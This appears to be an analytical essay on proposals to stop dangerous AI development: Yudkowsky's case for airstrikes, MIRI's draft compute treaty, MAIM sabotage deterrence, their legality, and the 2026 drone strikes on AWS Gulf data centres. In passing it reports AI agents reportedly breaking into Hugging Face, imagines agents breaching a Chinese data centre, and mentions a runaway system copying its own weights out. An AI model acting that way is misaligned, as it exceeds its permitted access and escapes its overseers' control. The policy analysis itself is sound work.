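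For that second reason, destroying one data centre helps only while the ban holds everywhere else. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a government that struck a rival's site while its own companies kept training larger models would gain very little.

Shapira, a supporter who has debated the proposal publicly, argues that any strictly enforced policy is backed by force, and that a state can avoid that force by keeping to the treaty. This is a good answer for states that sign and then cheat, but a less satisfying one for a state that never agreed to the rule.

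### The argument, and how much risk would justify a strike

The case for the airstrike can be set out in five premises:

1. Superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, wherever it was built.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce it, and afterwards may be too late, so governments must ban all large runs.
3. Governments can detect a forbidden data centre while there is still time to stop it.
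4. Diplomacy and sanctions may fail against a determined state, and destroying its data centre would then work.
5. Even allowing for the chance of nuclear war, a strike would do less harm on average than leaving the data centre alone.

Governments should therefore be ready to strike, and should say so in advance.

The case for airstrikes depends mostly on the premises that runaway AI would almost certainly cause human extinction, that rogue data centres can be reliably detected, and that milder measures would fail. A state cannot strike a data centre it has not found, and it would not need to if cutting off a country's chip supply were enough. The extinction premise makes a risk of nuclear war look acceptable, and Yudkowsky holds it with unusual confidence. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (Currier, 2025) reposts part of a New York Times profile whose writer recalls Yudkowsky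 putting the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%.

A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Counting only people alive today, a strike saves lives on average if:

*p × e > q × h*

Here *p* is the chance that this data centre, left alone, would lead to extinction, *e* is the share of that risk the strike removes, *q* is the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *h* is the fraction of humanity such a war would kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike removes 80% of the risk and a nuclear war would kill a quarter of humanity.

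| Chance that the site would lead to extinction | Highest risk of nuclear war at which the strike saves lives on average |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | Any risk |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.32% |

Someone who also valued future generations would accept a higher risk of war, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing and a war with survivors would not.

The relevant probability, *p*, is the risk from one site, which could be far lower than the risk from AI in general. If a secret data centre had a one in a thousand chance of producing superhuman AI, *p* would be about 0.1% even for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. He would probably reply that tolerating one violator would encourage others until the whole ban collapsed, so the risk of leaving the site alone is much higher. That is plausible, but the case for a strike then depends on predicting how other governments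 would behave.

Critics have mostly attacked the extinction premise. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one commenter put the risk of ruin at about 1% and called the proposals "deranged" at that level, but conceded that everyone would support something similar if the risk were 50% or more. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million.

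In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on near-certainty. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A 10% risk would be a strong reason for an international ban, but to decide whether to bomb a particular data centre, a government would also need to estimate what that data centre was likely to produce.

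### From the article to a draft treaty

Treaty drafts soon followed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) "using anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. Two months later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft agreement in 15 articles.

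The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and oversee a technical body. The agreement's main limits would apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training and the number of chips in one place or network.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
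| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

The ban would apply to training that companies already do. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the limit. People could keep using older models above the limit, since developers have already published the weights of many of them.

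Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the chip limit by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take 27 times as many operations today. They dislike restricting research, but without the restriction they would have to keep lowering the limits, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

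### How inspectors would look for violations

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters and bring them into declared sites. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun the work an operator claimed to have done. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing before it began.

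The Executive Council could demand entry to suspected secret sites within 24 hours, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence efforts and see everything the technical body collects. The draft also offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers.

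How well detection works depends on the size of the cluster. The second column below gives Scher and colleagues' assessments, and the last two extend their 16-chip calculation to larger clusters.

| H100 equivalents | Can governments find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
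| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in under two weeks, perhaps before anyone found it. A run a thousand times larger would take it decades. The assumption that violations would be detected is therefore strong if dangerous training requires enormous runs, but it weakens if better methods make small runs dangerous, which is another reason the draft restricts research.

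A declared site with 100,000 chips could exceed the training limit in three hours if its owner expelled the inspectors. A much larger training run would take months, and other states would have to act during that time. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips to lengthen this period, since a violator would first have to rebuild the supply chain. But they judged that monitoring could preserve the benefits of existing AI at an acceptable risk.

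### What could happen to a state that refused or cheated

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the member to give up chips.

If such measures failed, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The member would need credible evidence that a state or group was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not serve as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. Other members would agree not to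 retaliate.

Under the draft, a member could strike without the Council's permission. The Council would review the strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft's restraints are therefore weakest for the two countries most able to use force.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters, and it could still be targeted later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing this would be difficult. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

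### Building an "Off Switch" first

MIRI's researchers admit that neither Washington nor Beijing is close to accepting such an agreement. More immediately, they are asking for an "Off Switch", which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Governments would need to know where the chips are, have the legal power to stop them, and agree on who gives the order.

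Building the switch wouldn't commit anyone to using it. Governments that disagree about the risk of extinction could still want it for emergencies, such as a rogue system or a terrorist group's misuse of a model. Barnett and Scher, however, want it to lead to a halt that might last decades.

The Off Switch proposal still lacks a detailed design. Barnett and Scher's agenda contains about 400 research questions, and they consider what that design should be among the most important. The later draft agreement suggests that the United States and China begin by exchanging information about their data centres and setting up secure communication channels. They would then give notice of major training runs and test verification methods before adopting binding limits.

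Scher and colleagues also mention stronger mechanisms that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or keep important AI hardware in third countries that could confiscate it. Either mechanism would give a government something to try before an airstrike, but would require a great power to let a foreign government disable its most valuable computers. It might refuse for the same reasons it would distrust a licensed chip.

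### Whether a strike would be legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council.

The draft agreement relies on self-defence, citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and stating that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. A training run that might, months later, produce a system that might kill people is much harder to describe as an imminent attack, particularly if the government responsible intends no harm.

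A treaty wouldn't remove the legal difficulty. It generally can't impose duties on a state that hasn't joined it, and under Article 103 the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting agreement. A strike on a member that had consented in advance would be easier to justify, but its government could announce that it no longer consented.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* raised a similar objection, saying they knew of no treaty that permits force against non-members except to defend a member those non-members have attacked. The commenter thought Israel was right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 but that the attack was unlawful, and the Security Council condemned it at the time. Scher and colleagues cite more recent precedents, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June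 2025. These precedents show that governments are sometimes willing to carry out such attacks, which bears on whether a threat of force is credible, but they don't make the attacks legal.

The safest legal route is a Security Council resolution. All five permanent members have vetoes, so Russia, Britain or France could block one even if the United States and China agreed. This route could work against an isolated country, but not against a permanent member and probably not against a close ally of one. A strike that broke the UN Charter would be difficult to present as predictable enforcement of the law, which is how Yudkowsky defends his proposal.

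### Acting on a mistaken threshold

Scher and colleagues call their numerical limits guesses, but the draft's definitions treat any unauthorised development above them as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that trained a large translation model without permission would face the same presumption as one trying to build a system that could destroy humanity. The technical body could approve exceptions for safe uses, but its director could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, which could turn a project already under way into a violation.

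The evidence might be wrong as well. The same chips can train a model or serve one, and observers outside the building may struggle to tell which they are doing. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The draft's five-day deadline for explanations is meant to persuade states to wait before striking, but nothing compels them to do so in an emergency.

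MIRI's researchers defend the low limits by arguing that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that the mistake of setting the limits too high could be irreversible. This is a good reason to require inspections at a low threshold, but not to use the same threshold for military action, where a mistake would kill people and might start a war. The draft requires any strike to be proportionate, but it sets no higher limit that a project must pass before force becomes an option.

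### Striking a nuclear-armed state

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky considers what should happen if North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. He writes that diplomats should tell its government that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it would not survive the consequences, but he would still go ahead with the strike if it might.

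He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when leaders misread vague ones. His examples are Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Clear warnings would probably help, but North Korea's leaders would also have to believe that the attack would stop at one building. They could easily mistake the first missiles for the start of an attempt to overthrow them. The draft agreement forbids that aim and requires the attacker to say publicly what it is doing, but lets it delay the statement for security reasons, possibly until after the missiles have landed.

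North Korea is also a fairly favourable case, since it has few chips and the United States and China would be on the same side. American companies own most of the world's AI compute. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to threaten data centres in places such as Indiana and Texas, and few people in either country would believe the threat. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to keep to the agreement once they understand that a race to superintelligence would kill their own citizens too. With or without a treaty, if either government stopped believing that, the other would have to decide whether to threaten a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects.

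## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the threat to sabotage rival projects

Governments might make such threats without a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence before the rival could finish, and that a state expecting this might never make the bid. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War theory that neither nuclear superpower would attack the other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

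Under MAIM, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, the attack comes before a dangerous system exists. Unlike his proposal, MAIM has no agreed ban to enforce, so each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable.

### Why a state would attack a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even if the Americans kept the promise, they could lose control of the system, which would endanger both Russia and America's allies. Other states therefore have a motive to stop the project whether or not they think its owner can control it.

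Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Each generation of systems would build a better one, and a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close.

They also think sabotage is feasible. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies protect their secrets poorly against a capable state, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing all of this would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on staying ahead.

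### The ladder, and how to keep off its upper rungs

A state could start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

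Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to make this less dangerous. States would tell each other in advance what the steps of escalation are and which projects would provoke a response. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They would avoid protecting their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and would eventually allow inspections.

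Building data centres in remote places would limit the damage from an attack, but it could also make an attack more likely, because a government may be quicker to destroy a building if few people would die. Remote siting still seems worthwhile if the alternative is a strike on a building in a suburb.

The three authors present MAIM as a description of how states will behave, and they don't call for attacks. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents write that they expect it to become "the default regime". But the article also advises the United States on what it must make clear to rivals with destabilising projects, and such a warning is already part of a deterrence policy. In a comment under one critical essay, a defender of the paper conceded that the paper could have separated description from advice more clearly. The commenter took the advice to be that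 states should keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another, even as technology makes the projects easier to protect.

### The argument in three claims

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a review of the debate by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the theory into three claims. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage, though he thinks the roles could be reversed. Russia may have an even stronger motive than China, because it can't otherwise compete.

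| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25% for the whole chain. The estimates are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15%.

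**China expects to lose its power.** The argument for this assumes that the United States will gain a large lead over China in AI. Wildeford and Delaney doubted this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a six-month lead into an enormous one.

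Even a large lead in AI might not be decisive against a nuclear power. Delaney points out that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attempt to disable its whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes a more worried view.

Deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not expect China to fall behind suddenly. They see the competition as gradual and think the spread of useful applications matters as much as the power of the best model. Delaney's 70% is therefore a forecast that Chinese opinion will change, which he expects to happen as AI has more visible effects. But he also notes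 that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods lead to superintelligence. If these sceptics are wrong, China could find out too late to act.

**China attacks, and the attacks cause a real delay.** Governments take great risks to preserve their independence, and the United States can't easily make a credible promise to respect China's independence once it has the power to break that promise. But China could also lose everything by attacking American soil. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also observe that most people regard training an AI model as a normal business activity and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable.

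Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, although the norms around MAD formed after two atomic bombings had shown everyone what the weapon did, and there has been no such demonstration of superintelligence. Delaney thinks attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

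This claim is also harder to satisfy than it looks because his threshold is a six-month delay. Cyberattacks are the most likely form of sabotage, but a developer can usually recover from a corrupted training run by going back to a saved copy. Delaying a project by six months would probably take repeated attacks or physical damage, which China would be more reluctant to risk.

**The United States backs down.** Delaney thinks most Americans care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that the government could accept an outcome in which both countries remain powerful. This would be easier if China also slowed its own AI development. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, he expects the United States to escalate. American politicians might also see any concession as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing, since it did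 not act on many of its past "final warnings".

### How likely an attack must be to deter

A simple, purely illustrative model shows how demanding the theory's conditions are. Suppose a state is deciding whether to go ahead with a forbidden project. Let *d* be the chance that its rival detects the project in time, and *s* the chance that the rival then strikes successfully. Let *V* be what the state gains if the project succeeds and *C* what it loses if it is hit, both compared with stopping now.

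If the state goes ahead, it gains *V* with probability 1 − *ds* and loses *C* with probability *ds*. The threat deters it only if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, which is to say when:

*d × s > V ÷ (V + C)*

When the gain and the loss are equal, deterrence works only if the product of *d* and *s* exceeds 0.5. If each is 0.6, the rival will probably detect the project and, if it does, will probably stop it. But the product is only 0.36, so deterrence fails.

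| Size of the gain compared with the loss | Product needed | Value *d* and *s* must each exceed, if equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Three times | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Nine times | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND direct one of their main objections at the size of *C*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that halts its own AI development loses essentially as much as one whose project a rival has destroyed, because both lose the programme. In the model's terms, *C* is then close to zero, and the product must be close to 1. A state with nothing extra to lose will go ahead unless it is almost certain to be caught and stopped.

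MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, makes a similar point using deterrence theory. Abecassis distinguishes threatening to make a project fail (deterrence by denial) from threatening to hurt the state in other ways even if its project succeeds (deterrence by punishment). He doubts that sabotage can guarantee failure, so he thinks MAIM would have to fall back on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

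In the model, if *d* and *s* are both 0.6, the loss from punishment must be about 1.8 times the gain, which might be permanent security or dominance over every other country. A threat that severe is also harder to believe, because carrying it out would invite equally severe retaliation, so raising *C* would tend to lower *s*.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings and milder sabotage, others would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but a weaker one of MAIM as deterrence, since the state has gone ahead with its project despite the threat.

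Their stronger point is that the threat's effect depends on what a state expects its rival to do if it stops. If it thinks the rival will carry on, stopping looks terrible, which makes *V* larger and *C* smaller. If both sides stop and can check on each other, the opposite happens, and a fairly modest threat may be enough. MAIM's proponents hope that fear of sabotage will push states towards that kind of verified agreement. But the threat is least effective before the agreement exists, which is when it is needed to bring the agreement about.

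### Whether a rival would notice, and what would count as too much

Nuclear deterrence works, according to Wildeford and Delaney, because of seven features. They find four of them missing from MAIM and three uncertain.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's view of MAIM |
| --- | --- |
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Missing, because AI improves gradually |
| The victim can see an attack coming | Missing, because states may hide projects or misjudge what a model can do |
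| The victim knows who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain, because developers can rebuild or move their training elsewhere |
| Weapons don't act without orders | Uncertain, because an AI system might |
| Both sides understand all this | Missing so far |

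Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong way to judge MAIM. Under MAIM a state disrupts a project before it is complete, so it doesn't need a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike. They add that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would be responsible. They are right about retaliation, but a government that can't tell who damaged its data centre may blame the wrong country. In July 2026 OpenAI needed nine days to work out that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If agents like those had broken into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing could easily have mistaken it for deliberate sabotage.

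The red line is a harder problem. The United States could add chips and automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Abecassis adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. Training a model to be better at ordinary programming will probably make it better at AI research too, and even developers can't reliably predict by how much. They can also improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to follow all of this from outside.

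Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that the process might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, and that states could agree on an earlier line if this one proved too late.

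The model's result depends heavily on how long recursion takes. If a project lasted long enough to give a rival three independent chances to stop it, each with the same 0.36 probability of success, the rival would succeed at least once 74% of the time. That would be enough to deter a state whose gain and loss were equal. Real chances wouldn't be independent, though. A rival whose spies missed the project in March might well miss it again in June, and a developer who survived one attack would prepare for the next.

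Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and no rival has tested the threshold. But a power grid failure is easy to notice, while a company can automate its research on its own servers, where a rival may not see it. A vague red line makes it harder still to tell whether anyone has crossed it.

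This is why proponents want inspections. Abecassis finds the reasoning circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, which would create the same danger without MAIM. Spies could probably provide some of the missing information. They can notice a very large data centre without knowing how capable its models are, so a red line based on the number of chips would be easier to monitor than one based on automated research. Abecassis favours a red line based on chips, which would mean restricting advanced AI development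 much earlier, as MIRI wants.

### When only missiles would work

Detecting a rival's AI project is useful only if a state can also stop it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to disable only a few buildings to end one training run, but would have to disable far more to keep a country out of the AI race.

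Abecassis reports that in two series of war games, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Progress slowed on both sides, but he had not yet seen sabotage or even physical strikes stop AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and a game can only reflect what its designers and players assume about sabotage.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see a greater danger if defences improve. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task.) State-backed projects will probably have much better security than today's companies, and could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own software flaws. Better surveillance would also make covert sabotage difficult. Without hacking or covert sabotage as options, a state that wanted to stop a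 rival's project could threaten only missile strikes.

In one scenario, a government wrongly believes that its rival is training the most advanced model yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the government might fire on the building and risk a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't mention this paper, but some of their points are relevant to it. They think hardening a project would be slow and expensive, and they recommend that states agree not to do it. In their view, a state that did it anyway and refused talks and inspections would have revealed its hostile intentions, and others could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't say what those steps are, but if cyberattacks no longer work, the steps presumably include force, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

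Hardening a project is also poor evidence of hostility, because a developer has to protect its models from criminals and terrorists, and those precautions look much the same from outside as defences against rivals. Delaney's list of policies for supporters of MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it without missiles. This would conflict directly with preventing a runaway AI, because weak security that lets in a foreign intelligence service could also let a thief take the weights or help the system get a copy of itself out.

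Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary, because dangerous projects will stop needing conspicuous buildings as training methods and chips improve and developers learn to spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

### Whether the threat would cause the war it is meant to prevent

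A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block every later attack. Its rivals would therefore have to strike early, on uncertain evidence, or risk losing the chance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

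Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. On the hair-trigger concern, they say that frightened states would consider attacking with or without a written theory, and that agreed escalation steps and regular talks would make them less likely to panic.

That defence supports the talks better than it supports the threats. States could exchange information about data centres and discuss what alarms them without threatening to attack. An announced threat gives a developer a reason to hide its work, and misjudgement is most likely when work is hidden. But a state that has ruled out sabotage has less to bargain with when it asks for inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and nobody else in this debate has shown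 that they can.

RAND's researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and disperse, conceal and harden parts of its AI industry. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and would not restrict the pace of AI progress.

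Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no country faces sudden defeat, and his plan depends on this. If he is right, MAIM risks war over a danger that may never come. If AI systems that improve themselves do produce a sudden leap, countries would find it very hard to keep a promise not to attack. Dispersing and concealing data centres would also make a runaway AI harder to stop from outside. The owner could still switch off the machines, but officials acting against an unwilling or deceived owner would have more buildings to find.

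### What governments have signalled

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as a policy. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in those terms so far. The US government's public position has been closer to racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the US AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. They also cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI.

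Governments may still be secretly preparing to sabotage rival AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan how to disrupt it. They are probably right, but a plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. For its threat to be credible in the sense MAIM requires, a government would have to let its rival know that it could stop a project and roughly what would make it try.

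After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

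Such talks could eventually give MAIM's proponents some of what they want, since officials could discuss which projects would alarm the other side. They would fit Mazarr's promises of restraint equally well. Talks alone don't set red lines or let anyone inspect a data centre, and agreeing to hold them is not a threat of sabotage.

The incident channel may be more useful in the short term. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre, US officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The officials would first have to know whose agents were responsible, and China would have to believe the explanation.

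## What attacks on data centres and nuclear plants have achieved

Anyone who threatens to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres assumes that an attack would set the rival back. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 provide some evidence on this. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI system, so the strikes show what happens to software and data when someone damages the building. Attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran are better evidence of how a state reacts when another state bombs a technology it wants.

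### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. On 1 March customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, began reporting outages in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit its buildings and caused "sparks and fire", as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports. A day later it confirmed that drones had directly struck two data centres in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that firefighting had caused water damage, according to the Associated Press story *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (WTOP News, 2026).

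AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate but close enough to take over one another's work. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The failures affected rented computers, file storage, databases and the console customers use to manage them, according to an AWS notice reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. Banking apps and company systems in the region stopped working.

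AWS first estimated that recovery would take "at least a day". By 3 March it was warning of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The first three rows of the table come from *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a public log of the aftermath kept by the database company MongoDB, an AWS customer. The last row comes from Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

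| Date | UAE | Bahrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March | Two zones impaired; AWS expects recovery to take at least a day | One zone impaired; same estimate |
| 1 April | Two zones still impaired; customers can move out | MongoDB's customers can't run, move or restore their databases |
| 30 April | AWS expects recovery to take several months | Same estimate |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on all data held only in the region |

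Further drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again in late March, and a second zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. AWS said the damage was more than its backup arrangements could withstand. More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and only five had been restored in each, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

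The strikes were very effective at putting buildings out of action. A few drones did more lasting damage than a power cut would have, and one of the world's richest companies couldn't repair it in half a year. The fighting continued during that time, so repairs would probably have been quicker in peacetime.

### What survived outside the buildings

Most customers kept their data, but those whose only copy was in the affected data centres lost everything. AWS said that most of its UAE customers had restarted elsewhere by restoring backups or copying what they could still reach, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Some moved to Europe and the United States. Amazon also said that a large number of its Bahrain customers were running their applications from other parts of the world.

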